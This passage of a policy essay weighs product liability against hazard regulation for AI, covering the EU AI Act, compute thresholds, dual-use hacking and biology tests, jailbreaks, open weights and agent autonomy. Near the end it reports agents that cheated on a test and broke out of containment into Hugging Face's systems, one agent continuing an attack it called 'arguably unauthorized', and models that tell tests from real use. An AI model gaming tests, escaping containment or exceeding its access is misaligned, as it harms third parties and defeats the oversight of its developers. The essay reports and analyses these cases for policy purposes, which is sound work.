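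Hazard law has the opposite difficulty, because a hazard class depends on a narrow dangerous property and most of what a general model does is harmless. The "primary or common purpose" test that exempts petrol from American explosives law would also exempt frontier models, which people mostly buy for office work, study and programming. A law could cover models based on their capabilities instead, but if one user in a million wanted help with a serious crime, a permit system would have to vet 999,999 harmless people to stop that one, a problem that also arises with fertiliser.

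Narrow models are easier to classify. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes a drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for the most toxic molecules. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper proposes special rules for frontier models but leaves out narrow systems like this one, because more targeted rules would suit them better.

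### The electric motor

Some people conclude that governments should regulate only the applications of AI. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the online education company Coursera, made this case against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest models. In his letter *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) and in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he compares an AI model to an electric motor.

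1. A motor is a technology. It becomes an application when someone builds it into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.
2. The benefit or harm almost always comes from the application. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.
3. The motor's maker cannot control what other people build with it.
4. If the maker had to pay for every harmful use, it would close down or make motors too small for most purposes. We would lose the blenders and dialysis machines along with the bombs.
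5. Lawmakers can assess an application because they know what they want from it. They can set safety rules for blenders and ban some munitions.

So, Ng concludes, they should regulate blenders and bombs and leave motors alone.

The step about ruinous liability is the weakest. Ng is right that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse its model, but the law can require reasonable care without requiring a guarantee. The final text of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that causes $500 million in damage. Product law also applies to motors. In many states, if a motor catches fire in every blender that contains it, the victims can sue the company that made the motor.

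AI developers can also have more control than motor makers over how their products are used. A motor company cannot see how its motors are used once it has sold them, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can inspect requests and close accounts. Ng's comparison fits open-weight models better, because their developers give up that control.

### What the model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more precise reason to doubt that safety can be built into a model. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email might contain only a deadline and a request to click. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email, so it could avoid writing phishing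 emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive. Email providers can scan messages and browsers can block dangerous websites, whether a person or a model wrote the text. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends guarding against biological weapons by screening the people who order the materials. It also favours separate rules for each sector and more regulation of AI's use than of its development.

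Their claim is narrower than Ng's, because it is mainly about misuse and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They accept some exceptions, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful regardless of how they are used. They would also require any company that hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, whatever the application. An analyst who can see hundreds of requests from one account can infer much more about the customer's intentions than a model can from a single request.

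In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restricting which models companies can release. Because competitors can match the leading models within months, Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions would cause only a short delay, and that governments should invest in protecting hospitals, schools and power grids. But they admit that governments have done too little of this so far. That weakens the case for relying on such protections alone, because criminals can attack before they are in place.

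### One fault in a thousand applications

Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model can do regardless of the application, such as evading human control.

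Faults in an upstream model matter because many applications share it. Suppose a thousand companies build applications on a model that leaks private data whenever it reads a web page containing hidden instructions. If each company spends $50,000 on a workaround, together they spend $50 million, while the developer might be able to fix the model once for $2 million. The companies cannot retrain the model themselves, and some may not know about the fault until their customers' data has leaked.

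Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most easily. For phishing that may well be the email provider, but for a fault in a shared model it is usually the developer. No school or employer using ChatGPT, for example, could have withdrawn the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, as OpenAI did. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sensibly concludes that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the application, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

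A model can also do harm before it has any application. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum, describes an AI system still being tested in a company's data centre as "essentially a piece of math". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law that covered only applications would barely have applied to that incident.

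### The tutor and the fraudster

Leicht has a different objection to regulating AI one use at a time. He thinks a model that explains things well can tutor both children and criminals, and developers can't easily separate the two uses. Yet each interest group considers only its own field. Consumer groups want fewer scams, biosecurity experts want fewer dangerous answers and unions want to protect jobs. Leicht fears that lawmakers will give each group a rule and that nobody will add up what everyone else loses. He sees the EU AI Act as an example, because one system can face general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once. He has a similar complaint about liability, because a developer can't cancel one victim's claim by pointing to all the people it has helped.

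He is only partly right about liability, because the risk-utility test does weigh benefits. Suppose a chatbot provides $900 million worth of tutoring a year and also helps fraudsters steal $50 million. A filter would prevent $30 million of the fraud, but it would block so many innocent questions that pupils would lose $40 million worth of tutoring. Under the test, leaving out the filter is not a defect, so a claim over the fraud would fail because of the benefit to pupils.

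But the jury compares the chatbot with other possible designs, never with having no chatbot. If a better filter would prevent the same $30 million of fraud at a total cost of $10 million, a developer that leaves it out is liable for that $30 million, even though the tutoring is worth thirty times as much. This seems fair, just as a surgeon who has saved a hundred patients is still liable for leaving a sponge in the next one.

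Leicht's objection is stronger against strict liability that requires no defect, which would make the developer pay the whole $50 million even though it cannot collect payment for all the good its model does. The objection is also stronger against separate agencies. An agency responsible only for fraud might well require the first filter, because it is not responsible for lost tutoring.

Leicht also argues that product rules miss cumulative effects. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, the damage came from the spread of many phones and apps rather than from any single release, and each may have looked harmless when it went on sale. *AI as Normal Technology* draws a similar contrast between transport accidents, where investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, and social media, where researchers still disagree about the effects.

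Product law can address particular features, as the American claims over endless feeds show. But each victim has to link their injury to a particular company's design. A jury could not decide whether a country has too many AI companions, or compensate people because their society has become lonelier.

### Counting operations

Rules for general models have to specify which models they cover. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Many models fit that definition, so the Act has a stricter category for those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵.

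A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each weight in the model and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 300 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the European threshold but well below the figure of 10²⁶ in several American measures.

| Measure | Training compute | Other conditions | Outcome |
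|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Over 10²⁶, or 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Over 10²⁵ | The Commission can add models below the threshold | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Over 10²⁶ | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | Stricter duties for developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Signed into law |

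Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using it initially to identify models that might be dangerous, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and a regulator that waited for proof might act too late.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, however. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers settled on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations "rather arbitrarily". Ng compares regulating models by compute to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run equipment in a bioweapons laboratory. The 2023 executive order partly accepted this point by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data.

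A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful as AI progresses. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes only 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold. Developers can also improve a model by letting it work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute. And as chips get cheaper, more companies will train models that are above the threshold but ordinary by then.

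Ng would use reach instead of compute, with stricter rules for an application with 100 million users than for one with 100. This makes sense for misinformation or flattery, where the harm grows with the audience. But a rule based on reach would have missed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Compute is better for deciding which developers to question than for deciding how dangerous their models are. The AI Act partly allows for this, since a developer can try to show that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk.

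### The European rules in practice

The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models duties that don't depend on what customers use the models for. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

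The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission could not recall weights that are already public.

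These are considerable powers for a small staff. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had 36 people in its evaluation unit just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

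The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Europe is therefore enforcing rules on the underlying technology before most of its rules on applications, the reverse of what Ng recommended.

The first serious dispute is about models under test. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations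 to open that month or in January.

The Commission may lack the power it needs, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, a developer could avoid these duties during a model's most unpredictable period, before anyone outside the company has used it.

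Officials also need to hear about such incidents. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the reporting duty and urges regulators to interpret it according to its purpose, so that similar incidents are reported.

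### Regulating the developer

Leicht would rather regulate the inputs to AI, including the companies that develop it. Rules for a company can cover its security, testing and treatment of whistleblowers without requiring regulators to decide what each model is for. They can also apply before a model goes on the market, and they need less revision when the company replaces its models every few months. California's SB 53 partly follows this approach, using compute to identify frontier models but reserving its stricter duties for developers with large revenues.

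Company size is also an imperfect trigger for regulation. A small company with efficient methods might build a model as dangerous as a large company's, and a criminal who alters an open-weight model may have no revenue at all. Regulating the company also doesn't remove the trade-offs that worry Leicht. An inspector who reads a developer's test results still has to decide how much help with fraud is acceptable in exchange for a better tutor. But the inspector can at least consider both, while an agency responsible only for fraud would not consider the tutoring.

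Leicht accepts that his approach would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that narrower rules might have prevented. He thinks such harms are unavoidable in a large technological change, and that campaigning for product rules uses up political support that lawmakers need for more serious risks. New legislation may use up support in this way, but much of product law already exists, needs no campaign, and could stay in force alongside regulation of developers. Officials, or the neutral outside experts Ramakrishnan suggests as an alternative, could check how a developer investigates risks, while a hospital's X-ray software built on that developer's model would still have to meet the rules for medical devices.

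## Dual use

A hospital's security team might ask an AI model to find weak points in the hospital's network so the team can repair them. Extortionists might ask for the same thing, and the correct answer would be the same. Dual use means that one capability can serve both helpful and harmful ends. A frontier model is hard to classify because it has so many uses, but dual use would be a problem even for a model that did only one thing.

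### A model that works as asked

People who favour hazard law can build their best argument on the gang's request.

1. A model that gives a malicious user exactly what they ask for is working.
2. A product that works is not defective.
3. Product liability covers only harm that a defect causes.
4. So product liability does not cover the harm that the malicious user does.

The first premise is true in the everyday sense of "working", and the third is legally correct. The second is legally wrong because a working product can still have a design defect if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Developers can foresee that some customers will be criminals, and a chatbot that refuses the gang's request is an alternative design. Weak safeguards can therefore be a defect even in a model that does everything its users ask.

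A defender of the argument might reply that courts reject similar claims about handguns. But a handgun can't serve its purpose without the power to wound, whereas a chatbot can refuse to help extortionists and still do nearly everything its customers pay for. The handgun comparison works better when the helpful and harmful requests look identical. If no filter can distinguish the gang's requests from the hospital's, the only safer model is one that can't find weak points at all, and that model couldn't help the hospital find them either.

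Another difficulty for victims is that courts hesitate to hold suppliers liable for their customers' wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement, under which car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have valid driving licences. He thinks courts may have to limit AI developers' duties in some misuse cases too, but calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse.

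A narrower version of the argument still applies when a developer has installed every safeguard worth its cost and a criminal gets past them anyway. It also applies when someone steals the weights and runs the model without the developer's filters, although a victim might then sue the developer over careless security.

Suppose that criminals with unrestricted use of a model would cause $1 billion of harm a year. The developer's filters prevent 95% of that, but there is a 5% chance each year that thieves take the weights and make the filters useless. The expected harm is

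5% × $1,000 million + 95% × $50 million = $97.5 million.

Better filters that prevent 99% of the harm would reduce the total to $59.5 million. Of that, $50 million would come from the risk of theft, which no filter can reduce. A jury can treat the filters as product quality and ask whether the developer should have paid for better ones. The capability behind the filters remains a hazard, and the developer has to guard it against theft, much as a quarry guards its dynamite.

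A filter that stops 99% of malicious requests may still fail to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Developers can lower that chance by closing suspicious accounts. But in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of requests. AISI said the method worked against the best-defended systems.

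### Breaking into a simulated company

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of the institute's hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. In earlier tests, AISI deliberately left a weak route for the models to find. This time it left none, and the models had to work without human help.

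| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The result in the last row is unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. But the runs all used the same network, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

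AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured the hazard rather than the product OpenAI sells, and the results don't show how often the public version would help a criminal. Other conditions also favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network, though they had no login credentials.

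AISI still thinks the results may understate what the models can do. Both Astra models tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

Models improved very quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI test, on a small, weakly defended network. It finished the test in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which it expected to remain difficult for some time, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

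*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports more mixed results. In one set of challenges on real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, Elite. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's grades may not match what models find difficult.

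Developers can't easily leave hacking ability out of a model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks this ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company that trains a model to program better may therefore make it better at hacking without trying to.

### Cheaper attacks of a familiar kind

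Criminals' use of AI so far looks less dramatic than AISI's results. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, reports a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier.

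The attackers' software is itself dual use, since its developers designed it for security teams testing their own defences. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access they bought from illegal resellers.

A familiar attack can become much more common, and do much more damage, once it becomes cheap. Suppose a gang expects one attempt in 20 to bring in $5,000, making an average attempt worth $250. The gang would lose money if each attempt cost $429, GPT-6 Astra's median cost in AISI's test. It would make $82 per attempt at GPT-6.2 Astra's cost of $168, which would give it a reason to attack thousands of companies that weren't worth the trouble before. Real criminals have other expenses, and they would first have to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

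A week after its November warning, the NCSC responded to AISI's results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the November one described what criminals had been doing with the tools they could get, while the December one described what the best models can do without safeguards. In safety engineers' terms, the hazard has grown faster than the recorded harm. How much harm results depends on who gets access and how quickly organisations fix their defences.

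### Help with biology

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct because it would be unethical to have people try to build one with a model's help. Researchers can instead test what a model knows, or whether it helps people with related laboratory work.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. This kind of troubleshooting advice used to require an experienced colleague, and it is equally useful to vaccine researchers and to people who want to use a virus to cause harm.

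In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit and even a small disadvantage.

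A lack of laboratory skill and materials was therefore still a serious obstacle for beginners in mid-2025, regardless of what the models knew. The trial cannot show how much today's much stronger models would help beginners or people who already have some training. The hacking tests show that a negative result for one model may not hold for a later one. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded every time.

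According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Safety levels and trusted customers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. A level 2 model might produce some dangerous information, but the information is either too unreliable to be much use or already available through a search engine. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of autonomy. More dangerous models need better protection against theft and stricter safeguards on their use.

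In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. This reverses the usual burden of proof in product law.

A model qualifies for "Critical", OpenAI's top rating for hacking ability, if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating for both Astra models, mainly because of the second criterion. There is more doubt about the first, because Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenges.

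OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway, but with stricter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests. Thesis9 reports that only approved security specialists can use a version that refuses fewer requests, and that OpenAI still monitors them. The company is selling the same capability as two products, with safeguards that depend on the customer.

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It first gave access only to selected organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure. These organisations could look for flaws and repair them before the public got a model of similar ability. Ramakrishnan notes that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 more widely in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model.

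Anthropic went further in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A company that thought only about quality might have released the models and fixed the filters later, as software companies do with most faults. Anthropic's decision makes more sense if the models themselves are a hazard. But pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from using a model internally, and thieves could still steal it.

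Like the permit systems for explosives and pathogens, these arrangements use tiers, vetted users and secure storage. But the company that wants to sell the model also classifies it, chooses who may use it and can rewrite the rules. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary. A competitor with a similar model can adopt weaker tiers.

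Private vetting can also leave out people who need access. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, while the White House was still negotiating over Mythos Preview, the National Security Agency had it but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, did not. Vetting can fail to keep people out too, as the illegal resellers in the NCSC's findings show, because a developer's checks on its customers are of little use if one of them sells access to anyone who pays.

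### Three abilities and no obvious line

A law based on dangerous capabilities would have to say which ones count. Ramakrishnan doubts that it could do so clearly, and compares three abilities:

- running a long attack on critical infrastructure without human help, which could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage
- finding flaws in sophisticated code
- finding flaws in simple code.

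Almost everyone would call the first dangerous. The last is an ordinary part of programming, so a rule that covered it would cover every coding assistant on the market. Finding flaws in sophisticated code is the difficult case, because both the engineers who maintain a web browser and anyone who wants to attack its users need this ability. A model that has it and can also plan may have much of what it needs to run a whole attack.

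Ramakrishnan argues that the three abilities differ only in how much serious harm we can expect from them, and that this leaves no deeper distinction on which to base a line. A judge deciding whether an ability was "abnormally dangerous" would end up asking how likely the harm was, how bad it would be and whether the developer had a good enough reason to release the model. Judges already ask these questions in negligence cases, and he thinks they do so more openly there.

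Laws often set a threshold on a gradual scale. The 50-pound limit on permit-free black powder is an example, since the fifty-first pound is no different in kind from the fiftieth. A threshold can be useful if it is in roughly the right place and officials can apply it easily.

A legal limit on a model's abilities is harder to apply than a limit on the weight of black powder, because a model's measured ability depends on how people test it. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. Two honest testers who allow different amounts of computing power could therefore disagree about whether the same model exceeds the limit. Some models can also tell a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this could let dangerous abilities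 go undetected before release.

This uncertainty is a serious problem for strict liability, but less so for licensing. Under strict liability, a developer might not learn which side of the line its model was on until a judge decided after a disaster. A licensing authority could publish its test in advance and treat borderline models as dangerous until it knew more. Officials can also act on clear cases without resolving the borderline ones. For example, a model that repeatedly breaks into a well-defended network without help is easy to distinguish from a coding assistant that finds a missing bracket.

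### Help for defenders

The same abilities can make computers safer. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's statement that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever".

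Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix, while an attacker needs only one unpatched computer. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because automatic defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

Small organisations are likely to be the slowest to benefit. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a six-month programme of subsidised access, training and support for defenders who could not otherwise afford it. OpenAI announced the programme on the day it released GPT-6 Astra. The subsidy may do a lot of good, but it also brings OpenAI new customers. A water company with no security staff would still need people to fix the flaws a model finds.

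Restricting a model's release can give defenders time, but perhaps not much. AISI found in its tests of hacking ability that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A seven-month lead is just enough for a hospital that needs six months to replace its most vulnerable systems, but a four-month lead leaves it exposed for two months. The lead could be longer for the newest models, because AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. In April 2026, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, predicted that open models from China would have Mythos-like abilities within a year and a half.

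### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but a developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. Other people have copies, and the developer cannot close their accounts, monitor their requests or make them install a safer version. People with copies can also remove a filter that runs alongside the model, or weaken the model's own refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples).

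Model weights spread somewhat differently from physical hazards because people can copy weights as often as they like. Someone who steals dynamite can use each stick only once. Pathogens also multiply, but keeping them alive takes a laboratory and some skill.

A developer can't undo an open release, so it has a reason to wait for better information, but the delay may not be worthwhile. Suppose publishing a model would bring the public $100 million of benefits a month, and three months of testing would reveal whether it had an ability likely to cause $2 billion of harm. Waiting would cost $300 million in lost benefits. If there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability, waiting prevents an expected $200 million of harm, so it is better to publish now. If the chance is 20%, waiting prevents an expected $400 million of harm and is worth the delay. The developer would have less reason to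 wait with a closed model, because it could keep testing after release and withdraw the model if necessary.

Open weights also have safety benefits. They let independent researchers examine a model's inner workings and reduce the power of a few large companies. Ramakrishnan adds that once many models can carry out cyberattacks, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers. If criminals already have something just as good, the new model adds little danger.

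That argument is weakest for the first open model to reach a dangerous level, because criminals do not yet have an equivalent. Its developer may say that a competitor would have published one within months anyway. This might be true, but if every developer reasons this way, defenders lose those months each time, and the hospital loses time it could have used to replace its systems.

Product law can deal with only part of this. A victim might argue that a filter anyone can delete is a defective design, but would have to identify a reasonable alternative that lasts. One candidate is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported tests of this method on open-weight protein models. It was effective and selective, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. If no durable alternative exists, the victim is really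 objecting to the developer's decision to publish the weights.

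## Autonomy

Autonomy is a system's ability to choose and carry out long sequences of actions without step-by-step human direction. An autonomous system can cause harm that nobody intended, unlike the harm criminals intend when they use a model to attack a hospital. For example, a manager might tell an AI agent to cut the company's spending on rented computers. The agent could spend the night going through the accounts and shutting down machines that look unused, without anyone approving each step. If one of those machines held the only copy of the payroll records, the company could lose them.

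### Malfunction or expected danger

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to save money and the agent destroys records to do it. Someone who treats AI safety as product quality would call this a malfunction, since a better agent would have asked before deleting anything. Someone who treats it as a distinct hazard class would see an expected danger. People buy agents to find their own ways to reach a goal, and anyone who runs enough agents should expect some of those ways to be harmful.

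Kettle makers expect a few switches to fail, so the fact that an AI company expects some harm doesn't settle whether AI safety is a matter of product quality or a distinct hazard class. It matters more how much of the danger better engineering could remove, and at what cost. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a year, and one in 10,000 ends with an agent breaking into a stranger's computer, for a total of 100 break-ins. Better training would cut that to ten. If the training costs less than the harm from the other 90, leaving it out looks like a design defect.

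Nobody knows how to prevent the last ten break-ins, so they do not count as defects. The number of break-ins also increases with use. If the company runs ten million tasks the next year with the better agents, there will be 100 break-ins again, even though no agent has become worse.

The useful and dangerous parts of autonomy can be hard to separate. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence in an agent, much as miners want explosive power in dynamite. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can try to train an agent to give up when only forbidden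 methods are left.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, is the best test of the two descriptions so far. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities on practice targets, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

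| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission during training |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the service, and OpenAI's security team investigates |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents regain access to the internet |
| 9 July | An agent breaks into a customer's application on Modal, another AI company's platform |
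| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into another company. The victim had announced the attack four days before OpenAI found out. The delay was 55 days counting from the first unauthorised internet access. One OpenAI team had seen some of this access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. They had the service repaired and resumed the tests.

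The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

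The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the answer they needed, but kept going because they had misread how OpenAI would mark their work. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

### A faulty model and a failed container

Much of OpenAI's explanation supports the product frame. Training had reinforced increasingly complicated forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 test tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An obvious alternative design would be an agent that could report a task as impossible and stop. One agent also described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". A court could reasonably call an agent defective for continuing an attack that the agent recognises is probably forbidden.

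But OpenAI had not sold or distributed the research model, so American product liability probably would not apply. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, played a smaller part by copying private test data into a public dataset. The instances of GPT-5.6 Sol that did this were also running in OpenAI's own tests rather than for a customer.

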